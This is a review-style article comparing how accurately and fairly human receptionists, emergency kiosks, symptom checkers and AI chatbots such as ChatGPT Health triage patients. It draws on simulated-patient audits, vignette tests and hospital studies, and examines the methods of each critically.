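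A program that relied on the record would not have had the right information here. The clerk had it because a colleague happened to be within earshot, which is not a reliable safeguard either. It is also unclear from the field note whether recognising the address made her more careful or more suspicious.

At Elm, the third practice, the software did better than the staff. When a request came in for olanzapine, an antipsychotic used in schizophrenia, an alert warned that the patient was using less than the prescribed amount. This can be serious, because people who stop taking an antipsychotic may relapse. A receptionist said that they did nothing about under-use, and typed "aware" to clear the alert. At Beech, the fourth, staff skipped warnings about over-use unless a patient had used more than 175% of the prescribed amount. Patients who stopped ordering a medicine altogether rarely came to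 anyone's attention. The computer had tagged their records but had no authority to act, so nothing happened until somebody opened the record.

The four practices handled a medicine that was not on the repeat list in different ways.

| Practice | What staff did | How they told the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Beech | Restarted a past medicine and printed the prescription | A slip listing common problems, often with a suggested answer |
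| Clover | Waited for the doctor's reply before printing anything | A typed message that became part of the patient's record |
| Dale and Elm | Often printed it and left it for signature | A sticky note, such as "OK to give?" |

Beech's slip came back with the doctor's answer, so receptionists learned how to handle the next similar case. Receptionists at Elm learned little from the sticky notes used there, and most didn't know that the practice had a written procedure. Clover was the most consistent. Its clerks never issued anything outside the list, so they couldn't guess wrongly about tamoxifen, but they also had to pass about half of all requests to a doctor. One clerk had learned on a course that addictive medicines should not generally be on repeat prescription. She often saw them there but did not feel able to tell the doctors.

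Clover comes closest to how a cautious clinic might set up software today, with a program that completes the requests that match and passes on the rest. Its experience suggests that such a program can make safe decisions and still leave doctors with a great deal to do. The figure of half is probably too high now, because the fieldwork is more than fifteen years old and current software can easily match a brand name to its generic equivalent, which would remove some of the exceptions.

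Bookings also produce exceptions. A receptionist told Litchfield and colleagues that her practice expected patients to ring before five, but one woman rang at ten to six to say that her leg was blue and twice its normal size, which can mean a blood clot. The receptionist could have told her to ring back in the morning, but she went and found the doctor, who saw the woman within twenty minutes. Software that recognised the danger could have told the woman to go to hospital, which might have been just as safe, but it could not have gone looking for a doctor still in the building.

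The story reflects well on the person who told it, and receptionists are less likely to tell an interviewer about the evening when they did say "call back in the morning". Litchfield and colleagues also gathered that staff are readier to accommodate patients who understand and follow the system, so they may be less willing to bend a rule for somebody who is angry or doesn't know how the practice works.

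### Patients who would rather not say

Receptionists can't judge information that patients withhold. In the studies that Ban and colleagues reviewed, patients were reluctant to give receptionists clinical details and doubted their ability to make decisions. Some believed that receptionists hid appointments to protect the doctors. They were partly right, because Pope and colleagues saw staff hold back appointments, but the staff were saving them for patients in greater need.

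Some information is also lost because patients have to give it to, or in front of, other people. A busy desk offers little privacy, and receptionists often live nearby and may know the patient. One older woman told Pope and colleagues that she was uncomfortable talking there when people from her village might be present. A man in his fifties or older objected to having to justify himself. When he said that his problem was urgent, the receptionist would ask why, and she would agree that he had better see a GP only after he had explained his condition. Answering got him what he needed, but a shyer patient might have given up first.

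Receptionists are often as uncomfortable asking patients clinical questions as patients are answering them. One supervisor said of triage that "we're not clinical" and that she did not like making such decisions. Another receptionist recalled a conversation with a woman that moved from a cough to her bowel movements. Across the literature, Ban and colleagues found that receptionists felt confident about administrative work but anxious about anything clinical, including repeat prescriptions and abnormal test results. Yet in two of the studies, GPs regarded sorting patients as an extension of booking and therefore not clinical.

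That may help to explain why practices taught so little of it. Litchfield, Burrows and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the invisible workforce*, asked receptionists in England and Wales what training they had received. Of the 70 who replied, 51 had been trained in customer service and only 18, about a quarter, in basic triage. The true share could be well above or below a quarter, because the researchers calculated that they needed 383 replies to represent the workforce, the replies date from 2016 and 2017, and nearly half of the respondents who gave a region worked in the Midlands. Stockwell and colleagues later found that most receptionists learned the work from one another, which also suggests that few had formal triage training. NHS England has since introduced training in directing patients to the right service, including how to recognise serious cases. Any comparison between software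 and receptionists will depend partly on whether the receptionists had taken this training.

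## Tests of receptionists' own accuracy and fairness

Observation can't settle whether a receptionist was right to make a caller wait, so some researchers use simulated patients. A trained person phones a clinic with a scripted illness for which the researchers have already decided the correct answer, and the receptionist doesn't know that the call is a test. Callers describe the same symptoms to every clinic, so the answers can be compared. Liyange, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the usability of simulated patient methodology in dental clinics*, add that the method keeps staff from changing their behaviour for an observer.

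The method can also test fairness. In an audit study, researchers keep the script the same and change one thing about the caller, such as name, language or insurance.

### Ten invented strokes

The fullest test of English receptionists concerned stroke, where delay does lasting damage. In their plan for the study, Sheppard, Singh and colleagues (2014) explained that clot-dissolving drugs have to start within four and a half hours, and that patients who ring their practice first are less likely to get them.

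Mellor, Sheppard and colleagues (2015), in *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of Patients with Stroke (RECEPTS)*, reported a test of how receptionists handled calls about stroke. Between May and October 2013, five role players made 520 calls to 52 practices in Birmingham and Solihull, presenting the same ten cases to each. Practice managers had added dummy records so that receptionists who looked up a caller would find a patient. Staff knew about the study but not that it concerned stroke, and as far as the researchers know, they spotted only one of the calls. The correct response was to tell the caller to ring for an ambulance or to put the call through to a GP at once. Telling callers to make their own way to hospital counted as a delay, partly because ambulance crews warn the hospital that a stroke patient is coming.

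Receptionists answered correctly in 69% of the calls and treated the other 31% as less urgent than they were. All ten callers described strokes, so the study couldn't measure how often receptionists send people to hospital unnecessarily.

A panel of clinicians, receptionists and stroke survivors had graded the scripts by difficulty. In the easy ones, the caller described at least two of the signs that public campaigns teach (a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech). The difficult ones included a weak arm with no other symptom, and vomiting with double vision, which can come from a stroke at the back of the brain. The odds of a right answer were 0.55 times as high for moderate calls as for easy ones, and 0.15 times as high for difficult calls as for easy ones. Those ratios and the overall total give roughly 84% right for easy calls, 74% for moderate and 44% for difficult.

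The 44% figure overstates how well receptionists recognized the difficult cases themselves, because much of their success came from a caller's own guess at the diagnosis. In one difficult script, the caller listed the vomiting and double vision but also said that it might be a stroke, and 48 of the 52 practices treated the call as an emergency. On the other two difficult scripts, receptionists must have been right only about one time in five.

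Real calls may be closer to the hard scripts than to the easy ones. Mellor and colleagues cite research in which only 3% of stroke patients who rang for an ambulance mentioned more than one symptom. The role players also mentioned the sudden onset, within the past two hours, only if the receptionist asked. Half the calls lasted less than two minutes.

Receptionists made some of the mistakes because they didn't know the signs. Of the 183 who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 73% could name all three campaign signs, but only 29% named any common sign of a stroke at the back of the brain. Just 14% had received formal training on stroke. Sheppard told the GPs' magazine Pulse that the team was surprised receptionists did so well, given how few had been trained.

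The 69% probably reflects how receptionists perform in fairly good conditions. Only about one in five of the practices in the area agreed to take part, and the role players called in mid-morning and mid-afternoon to avoid getting in the way of real patients. Nobody has run the same test at a busier time, such as ten past eight on a Monday. If Lipsky is right about the effects of pressure, receptionists would ask fewer questions then and miss more strokes with less obvious symptoms.

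### Other urgent cases

Dutch practice assistants have the same job as English receptionists but usually have three years of vocational medical education, so they should do better. Smits, Hanssen and colleagues (2016), in *Telephone triage in general practices*, gave 474 of them written cases and asked how soon each patient needed care. The assistants agreed with the reference answer 63.6% of the time, overestimated the urgency 19.3% of the time and underestimated it 17.1% of the time. They recognized 76.7% of the highly urgent cases and wrongly rated only 6% of the others as highly urgent.

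The assistants were much better at spotting the most urgent cases than at spotting serious illness that was less dramatic. They chose one of the two fastest responses in 234 of 247 judgements (95%) when the patient needed help immediately, but in 316 of 470 (67%) when the patient needed a GP within the hour.

Even these figures come from a fairly easy test, because the researchers wrote 36 cases but kept only the 19 on which their expert panels largely agreed.

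American gynaecology offices did far worse. Mandell, Avila and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Gynecologic Emergency Triage and Appointment Wait Times*, phoned 557 offices in July 2024. Some callers reported a positive pregnancy test after having their tubes tied, which can mean a pregnancy growing outside the womb. Others reported a large pelvic abscess and a new discharge. Staff sent only 60 of these 279 callers (21.5%) to an emergency department, a nurse or a doctor. They did so more often for callers with less urgent problems, a bladder infection or recurring vaginitis (82 of 279, or 29.4%).

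The exact percentages are doubtful. The two groups add up to 558 calls, but the researchers' count of exclusions leaves only 432. Some of the 279 emergencies may therefore never have reached a receptionist who could have answered, in which case the true rate was higher than 21.5%. A same-day appointment also counted as a failure. But the uncertain totals affect both groups, so they probably don't explain why the emergencies did worse than the bladder infections. A likelier reason is that a positive pregnancy test doesn't sound dangerous to someone who doesn't know what it can mean after sterilisation, whereas a bladder infection sounds painful.

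Mandell and colleagues also cite an earlier test of American urgent-care centres for bone and muscle injuries. Callers described a build-up of pressure in the leg that can lead to the loss of the limb, and staff sent fewer than 20% of them to an emergency department. Staff asked fewer than 5% of callers any follow-up questions, and the callers they did ask were four times as likely to go to the right place. The questions may have uncovered the emergency, or staff may have asked them only when they already suspected one.

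Trained nurses make these mistakes too. *Development and testing of the KERNset* cites earlier research on phone triage in which about 10% of all contacts were potentially unsafe because staff underestimated the urgency. The figure was 50% in studies that used high-risk simulated patients. Tests that use only dangerous cases will find a lot of under-triage whoever answers the phone, so the 31% for strokes does not measure the share of a practice's ordinary callers who come to harm.

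Giving staff software to follow seems to cause the opposite error. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, a study of English phone lines where staff without clinical training make the first assessment, reports that these staff send on many people who don't need urgent care.

Tests should therefore compare any machine with staff separately on obvious emergencies and on less obvious urgent cases. Receptionists and practice assistants are right between 84% and 95% of the time on obvious emergencies, which leaves little room for improvement. On less obvious urgent cases, they are right about 20% to 67% of the time, so a program wouldn't have to be very good to beat them.

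### Names, accents and languages

In *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments*, Wisniewski and Walker (2020) had seven women call doctors' offices in Texas and ask for the next available appointment as a new patient. Three were white, two Black and two Hispanic, and each used a made-up name that signalled her race or ethnicity. They all gave the same information, and said they had no insurance only if asked. They got through to 804 schedulers.

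| | White callers | Black callers | Hispanic callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler asked about insurance | 38.5% | 80.9% | 63.1% |
| Scheduler offered an appointment | 56.2% | 88.4% | 77.2% |
| Average wait for the appointment | 8.6 days | 12.2 days | 11.2 days |

Black and Hispanic callers got more appointment offers, which the insurance question seems to explain. Callers who had to answer it were about 51 percentage points more likely to get an offer, and after the researchers adjusted for this, race made no significant difference. They suspect that Texan offices were trying to avoid patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and welcomed callers who would pay their own bills. If so, the schedulers guessed at callers' insurance from their names or voices, which is still discrimination even though these callers gained from it.

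The longer waits are harder to interpret. The Hispanic callers happened to call about an hour and a quarter later in the day than the white callers, and each later hour was associated with a wait 1.2 days longer. Adjusting for the time of the call nearly eliminated the Hispanic gap. The gap for Black callers stayed at three to four days but became too uncertain to rule out chance. Among callers who had to answer the insurance question, however, Black callers waited seven days longer than white callers. There were only two Black callers, so one woman's phone manner could have affected the result.

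An earlier pilot, *Are you accepting new patients?* (Leech, Irby‐Shasanmi and Mitchell, 2018), found a clearer disadvantage for callers who sounded Black. In its 205 audits of children's and family doctors across the United States, each a pair of calls, offices were less likely to tell these callers that they were taking new patients. Wisniewski and Walker report that schedulers who took a caller to be Black were also seven times as likely to ask whether the child was on public insurance. Both studies found schedulers making assumptions about callers' finances based on race, but their results differ on whether those assumptions kept patients out.

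In the gynaecology calls, each office got one call from a patient with a popular private plan and another from a patient on Medicaid. Staff escalated slightly more of the privately insured callers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The gaps by language are much bigger. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Access to New Clinic Appointments for Patients With Cancer*, made 985 calls to American cancer clinics. Callers got an appointment, or at least instructions for booking one, in 61.4% of calls in English, 36.4% in Spanish and 19.0% in Mandarin. The successful Mandarin calls took 18 minutes on average, compared with six for English. *A qualitative mystery shopper study* also found a gap at doctors' offices in three American metropolitan areas, where 31 of 66 English calls and 18 of 63 Spanish calls ended in an appointment. Many of the failures in that study were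 unrelated to language, because nobody answered or the number was wrong.

Staff caused only part of the language barrier at the cancer clinics. In 151 of the 586 Spanish and Mandarin calls, staff said no or hung up when the caller asked whether they spoke the language. In another 110, an automated menu asked for a keypress or spoken reply, gave no instructions in the caller's language, and ended the call. Wisniewski and Walker suggest that automated booking might reduce racial gaps because it removes the human gatekeeper, provided it creates no new barriers. The clinics' phone menus were such a barrier, although they were much cruder than software that can speak Mandarin.

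All of these audits took place in the United States. English receptionists have no reason to ask about insurance, which was the most common trigger for unequal treatment in the Texan calls. Booking in England could still be unfair, and an audit there could find a gap that Pope and colleagues would have missed because they kept no count.

### Whether training helps

In the most direct trial, Australian researchers tested a guide they had designed called POPGUNS, which takes receptionists through a set of questions and then gives the caller a priority, from immediate to a few days' wait. According to ISRCTN's *Evaluation of POPGUNS* (2016), they randomly assigned practices to receive either the guide and a teaching session or only a copy of the national standard on scheduling. Receptionists judged eight written cases at the start and eight similar ones four months later. The trial ended in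 2015, and its register entry lists no results.

Hall, Phillips and colleagues (2011), in *Where there is not gold standard*, explain why receptionists' triage is difficult to test. There is no agreed standard for safe triage by a receptionist, and practices differ in what they can offer, so the team had to set up a panel to decide what counted as a good answer. Written cases also only approximate what receptionists do on the phone.

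Few other trials exist. Of the British studies that Ban and colleagues reviewed, six were purely quantitative, and only one of those was a controlled trial. The effect of training receptionists about domestic violence is also hard to isolate, because it usually makes sense to train the whole practice. The number of referrals to a support service then mostly reflects what doctors and nurses did during the consultation. It would not show any help a receptionist gave, such as noticing that a partner answered every question or finding the patient somewhere private to talk. To measure receptionists' contribution, a trial would have to train only the clinicians in some practices and everyone in others.

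The Dutch study offers some indirect evidence that feedback improves assistants' accuracy. Neither triage training nor more frequent use of a triage guide was associated with fewer mistakes. Assistants who had a fixed daily meeting with the GP had an error rate about six percentage points lower, though that result only just reached statistical significance. The meetings may not be the cause, since better-run practices may be more likely to hold them. But unlike a one-day course, a daily meeting lets assistants find out what happened to the previous day's callers, much as the slips at Beech came back with the doctor's answer.

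Mellor and colleagues cite modelling in which good stroke training raised the number of patients who get clot-dissolving drugs by up to 16%. They also expect the training to send more people to hospital who turn out not to have had a stroke.

### Tone of voice and special cases

Of the three kinds of judgement that front-desk staff make, these tests cover only informal triage properly. Their design gives receptionists almost no chance to notice distress. Mellor and colleagues told their role players to keep the same tone and urgency each time they used a script, which is sensible in a test of whether receptionists recognise symptoms. The Dutch cases were written, so receptionists heard no voice.

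The man with the cough would make a good test of receptionists' judgment. Researchers could play half of the practices a recording of him speaking smoothly, and the other half a recording of the same words with a stop for breath in the middle. If receptionists gave the breathless version an earlier appointment, that would be the first solid evidence that they catch what a form would miss. Researchers could also play both recordings to an AI phone receptionist. None of the studies here included a similar test.

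Exceptions are harder to script. The Spanish and Mandarin calls come closest, since they didn't fit the clinics' usual procedure, and staff often ended them at the first question. But researchers can't settle a single right answer to most exceptions in advance, because it depends on which doctor is in the building and what the practice did last time. Simulated callers are also strangers with invented records, so the method can't test what a receptionist knows about patients who have been ringing her for years.

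## Accuracy tests of kiosks, symptom checkers and chatbots

Researchers test intake software either on real patients, who are also assessed by a nurse or doctor, or on written case descriptions. None of the studies described here gave the same cases to software and to receptionists, so any comparison between the two is indirect.

### Kiosks in emergency departments

Lammila-Escalera and colleagues reviewed five kiosk studies, only two of which measured accuracy. The software gave 27.0% to 30.7% of patients the same priority as the triage nurse did. It rated 59.2% to 65.0% as more urgent than the nurse did and 8.0% to 10.1% as less urgent.

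The larger of the two studies, *Agreement and validity of electronic patient self-triage (eTriage) with nurse triage* (Dickson, Dewar and colleagues, 2022), compared kiosk and nurse ratings of the same 25,333 adults at two British hospitals. The kiosk identified 88.5% of the seriously ill patients and the nurses identified 53.8%. This difference is unlikely to be chance, because the margins of error do not overlap (77.9% to 95.3% for the kiosk, 41.1% to 66.0% for the nurses). But margins that wide imply that the comparison depends on only about 60 seriously ill patients.

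Part of the kiosk's lead probably comes from cautious ratings. If a system rates most patients as more urgent than the nurse does, it will put more of the seriously ill near the front, along with many people who could have waited.

Dickson and colleagues also report a specificity of 88.5% for the kiosk and 80.6% for the nurses in predicting which patients were at low risk. Specificity normally means the share of non-urgent cases that a test correctly rates as non-urgent, and a kiosk that over-triaged six patients in ten is unlikely to score well on that. The figure more likely reflects how seldom the kiosk put a higher-risk patient into the low-risk groups, a mistake that a cautious system can easily avoid. It doesn't show that the kiosk could identify the people who could safely wait.

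Two Canadian studies tested simpler tools in Saskatoon. One, *A Comparison Between Computer-Assisted Self-Triage by Patients and Triage Performed by Nurses* (Trivedi, Littmann and colleagues, 2021), gave 492 patients a short set of yes-or-no questions on a tablet. The tablet put 146 of them in the most urgent category, where the nurses put nobody. It under-triaged 8% of patients overall, but the nurses had put 290 in the least urgent category, so those patients could not be under-triaged. The nurses put 47 patients in the second most urgent category, the highest they used. The tablet rated 17 of those (36%) too low according to the paper's tables, or 11 (23%) according to its text.

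*A comparison of self-triage tools to nurse driven triage* (Trivedi, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two new tools on 223 patients. The first rated patients as more urgent the more questions they answered "yes" to. One of its questions for bone and joint problems was whether the patient could walk, so under the scoring the paper describes, being able to walk raised a patient's urgency rating. The second averaged four sliding scales, for pain, worry, urgency and effect on daily life, so somebody in severe pain who wasn't worried would score in the middle. It under-triaged 51 of the 61 patients with bone and joint problems who used it.

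In the newest of these studies, *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, Önler, Serin and Caglar (2026) tested a tablet program with 2,274 patients at a Turkish university hospital. Emergency doctors then assessed the patients without seeing the program's rating. The program flagged 93.9% of the patients the doctors considered urgent, but recognised only 28.7% of those they considered non-urgent.

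The pain slider caused some of this over-triage. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10, the slider started at 5, and a score of 5 counted as urgent. Of the 411 patients with a recorded score, 108 gave exactly 5, more than twice as many as chose either neighbouring number. Many of them had probably pressed the button without moving the slider.

| Tool | Patients | Same rating as the professional | More urgent | Less urgent |
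|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTriage kiosk, two British hospitals | 25,333 | 30.7% | 59.2% | 10.1% |
| Tablet questions, Saskatoon, 2021 study | 492 | 27% | 65% | 8% |
| Phone questions, Saskatoon, 2024 study | 142 | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Sliding scales, Saskatoon, 2024 study | 159 | 28% | 10% | 62% |
| Tablet questions, Türkiye | 2,274 | 42.6% | 51.1% | 6.3% |

The range suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how people write the questions and set the cut-offs. Developers at an eye hospital in Rotterdam kept revising a self-triage program, and its sensitivity rose from 67% to 80% and its specificity from 69% to 78%, according to Joseph, Summerscales and colleagues (2023), in *The use of kiosks to improve triage efficiency in the emergency department*. The early test was small, so some of the gain could be luck. The task was also easier because every user had an eye problem.

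### Patients whom the kiosk studies left out

All of these results come from people who could use the machine. In the 2021 Saskatoon study, the researchers excluded patients who came by ambulance or did not speak or read English, and enrolled nobody after midnight. A researcher stood by to help because some patients found the tablet difficult. The questions hardly covered neurological or mental health problems.

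In the 2024 study, the researchers dropped 39 of the 279 people enrolled because the complaint chosen on the phone didn't match the one the nurse recorded. A clinic would particularly want to know about those patients, because someone who picks the wrong complaint gets the wrong questions.

The Turkish study excluded people who couldn't speak Turkish or use the tablet on their own, and nurses had already taken out the sickest patients. Of the 3,244 people who registered, 970 chose "Other" because the program didn't cover their problem, so a receptionist would still have had to deal with them. About a third of the 970 had a muscle, joint or limb complaint. At the British hospitals, 17,031 of the 43,788 adults who attended did not use the kiosk.

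The software worked less well for some patients even when they could use it. The Turkish program under-triaged 11.5% of patients aged 60 or over, almost twice its overall rate. Önler and colleagues point out that older people often have less typical symptoms and may under-report them. The man with the cough is 74 and has got used to his breathlessness, so the program might under-triage him. Joseph and colleagues describe an American children's hospital where families with less education took longer than others to enter a medical history at a kiosk, but not to give one to a nurse.

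Figures from an emergency department also don't carry over directly to a family doctor's clinic, where a larger share of people have something minor. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, 20 of them emergencies, a program that performed as the Turkish one did in the hospital would flag about 19 of the 20 emergencies and about 700 of the other 980 contacts.

### Symptom checkers

People use symptom checkers at home before seeing a professional, which makes accuracy harder to measure. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* reports one of the few tests with real users, covering 877 assessments by Omaolo, a Finnish symptom checker. Omaolo's advice matched a nurse's in 53.7% of cases. The researchers classed 97.6% of the assessments as safe, but sensitivity was only 62.6%, and Omaolo under-triaged 22 cases for every 100 it triaged suitably. The "safe" group must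 therefore include many people whom Omaolo advised to seek care less urgently than the nurse did.

Most other tests use vignettes. Researchers have audited symptom checkers this way since at least 2015. In reviews that Önler and colleagues cite, agreement with the reference ranges from about 33% to 90%, depending on the product and setting.

Vignette tests are cheap and repeatable, and they put nobody at risk. Researchers can include illnesses that a single clinic might see once in ten years. They can also change one detail to see whether the answer changes, just as audit studies change a caller's name.

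### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at the New York hospital system tested the chatbot within days of its launch.

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases. Three doctors decided how soon each patient needed care, with choices ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The team gave the chatbot 16 versions of each case, for a total of 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, such as having no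 insurance.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%). For minor problems, it sent 83 of 128 patients (65%) to a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

Race and sex made no significant difference, although there were too few errors to rule out a small one. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when someone in the story had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when no one had.

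In one of the emergencies, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four inhaler doses had only partly helped. Test results suggested the patient's breathing was beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The message contained all the facts, so the error was one of judgement.

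The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT Health shows a banner with a crisis line's number, as it is supposed to when a user is at high risk of suicide. They used seven stories involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without laboratory results and vital signs, and collected 224 answers. In one story where the patient had identified a method, the banner appeared all 16 times without the results and vital signs and never with them, though they had no bearing on the danger. In two other stories with a method, it never appeared.

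Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Mount Sinai that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the full figures look more erratic than inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers when the patient had a suicide method in mind, 23 of 96 when the patient was suicidal without a method in mind, and 2 of 32 when the patient's suicidal thoughts were passive. Nearly all of the banners came from two of the seven stories. An erratic alert is no more reassuring, because a clinic couldn't predict when it would work.

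### The same emergencies in other formats

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse reported. The test prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

The 52% also depends on very few cases. They cover two illnesses, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each presented with and without test results. The asthma cases produced 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Combining the two groups would lower the error rate to 17%, but that figure would be no more meaningful than 52%, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

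Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia. With the original prompt, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same versions of the cases. The researchers then varied how the message was written and how the model had to reply, and the error rate on the four emergency cases changed a great deal.

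| Message | Reply | Under-triage on the four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original format, with a letter | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

Scoring explains much of the difference. In free text, the models typically told the patient with diabetes to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two other language models marked the replies and placed advice like this in the "24 to 48 hours" category. When the same models had to answer with a letter instead, they nearly always chose the emergency department. A doctor on the team, who couldn't see the markers' scores, rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe.

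Making a chatbot answer with a letter didn't always help, however. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could reply in its own words.

The 52% is therefore not a sound estimate of the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. The replication can't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test it. The six models also rated the asthma patient without test results as less than an emergency in most attempts, whatever the format. Either the models share a weakness or the original doctors' standard was too strict, as the doctor who checked the replies thought. Conditional advice also leaves the last step to the patient, who may be too ill or frightened to take it.

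### Psychiatric emergencies

Mental health is a harder test in some ways, because there's usually no blood test to confirm a diagnosis. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each chatbot 112 purpose-written cases covering problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), though in all 23 they still recommended help within 24 to 48 hours. With the judgement of a panel of clinicians as the reference instead, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

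In many of these errors, the chatbots recognised that the person was getting much worse but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. A person who is too confused to look after themselves can be in as much danger as someone with a suicide plan.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 overstated how urgent the case was. The chatbots did worst with people who needed an assessment within a week. They got only 19.6% of these cases right, and four chatbots got none right. Clinicians agreed less often about cases in the middle of the scale, but that does not explain the whole gap, because the chatbots also did badly on middle cases where the clinicians agreed.

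The chatbots were fairly good at ranking the cases by urgency, but they set the cutoffs between categories in different places. A correction worked out for each chatbot improved its accuracy on newly written messages about the same cases, without reducing the share of emergencies recognised. Some over-triage therefore depends on where the cutoffs are set. A clinic could move them to suit the number of appointments it has, which is the kind of rationing that Lipsky described.

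Newer models did not reliably do better. The newer version recognised more emergencies than the older one in two of the four product families compared, the same number in one and fewer in the other. Companies have since released stronger models.

All 23 missed emergencies had high confidence ratings, as did 95.6% of all the answers. Sending only the doubtful cases to a person, as Alkhatib and Bernstein suggested, would have caught none of these emergencies.

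### Fixed questions against a language model

Many clinics will have to choose between a language model and software that asks a fixed set of questions, as a kiosk does. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, using 10,030 records of emergency patients from an American hospital database. One system was GPT-5.2 with written instructions. In the other, a statistical model set the priority from the patient's details and symptoms, and a language model only handled the wording.

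Compared with the priorities that triage nurses had recorded, the language model under-triaged 13.1% of patients and the fixed system under-triaged 29.8%. The two over-triaged at similar rates. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers tested the fixed system on the records they had used to build it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is.

The fixed system also made bigger errors. Among patients in the most urgent of five categories, it put 45.1% at least two levels too low, compared with 1.9% for the language model. Both did worse with sudden neurological problems, where the language model under-triaged 26.3% of patients and the fixed system 58.3%.

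The fixed system was more consistent. When the researchers ran 40 cases 20 times each, it never changed its rating of a case, while the language model gave its most common rating in 85% of runs on average. Consistency makes a tool easier to check and arguably fairer, but a consistent tool also repeats the same mistake for every similar patient.

The nurses had seen the patients and taken their vital signs. Neither system had that information, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable. The hospital later admitted every patient in the sample, and only 43 were in the two least urgent categories, so the results can't show how either system would handle the sore throats and repeat prescriptions that fill a clinic's morning.

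### When the story is already complete

The writer of a vignette has already done part of the triage. The ChatGPT Health cases are written in the first person, but they give exact durations, a count of inhaler doses and, in half of them, test results with their normal ranges. The psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the right answer. Few people in a crisis send a clinic messages that long and complete.

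These tests therefore measure judgement and largely assume that the model already has the information it needs. ChatGPT Health could take into account that the asthma patient spoke in full sentences only because the case mentioned it. A model could react to the pauses of the man with the cough only if a vignette mentioned them, and his problem is that nobody has written them down yet.

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of patients who could safely stay at home when the message included test results and vital signs, and 95% when the message left these out. Most people who contact a clinic have no such results to offer, so the 95% figure is closer to what intake software would face. More information did not always help. With ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health made five errors in 16 answers when it had the laboratory results and none without them, apparently because some of the readings looked reassuring.

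A few researchers have started to test whether models notice when information is missing. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models each patient's story in stages. When the right first step was to ask a question before recommending anything, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with instructions to be brief, safe and practical. In response to "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of reasons to call an ambulance. It left the questions that would have decided between the two until the end, where a dizzy person may not read them.

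The percentage from *CARE-Bench* is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and sorted the models' replies. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked the cases that needed it. Still, a system that usually gets only one chance to reply in a test could plausibly have a habit of jumping to advice.

In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) had the models interview simulated patients built from real emergency records. Each patient would reveal a fact only if it was in the record and the patient could have known it at the time. The researchers scored the models' questions separately from their final judgements, and the models that did well on one did not consistently do well on the other. A clinic that buys the software with the best vignette score may therefore get software that is poor at taking a history.

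Simulated patients are also easier to interview than real ones. In Heerschap and colleagues' interviews, the language model's patient gave short, direct answers and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of them. Clinicians still gave both systems their lowest or near-lowest marks for asking enough questions. The fixed system's patient could answer only yes or no, and it was set to answer "no" about any symptom missing from the notes, so unrecorded symptoms counted as absent. In total, 78% of its answers were "no". Real patients forget, guess, and leave out what embarrasses them, which is why an Oxford trial used 1,298 people instead of simulated patients.

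## Experiments with people who describe their problem to a machine

The Oxford trial tested whether members of the public make better decisions about an illness with a chatbot than without one (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed which of five options the patient should choose: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario.

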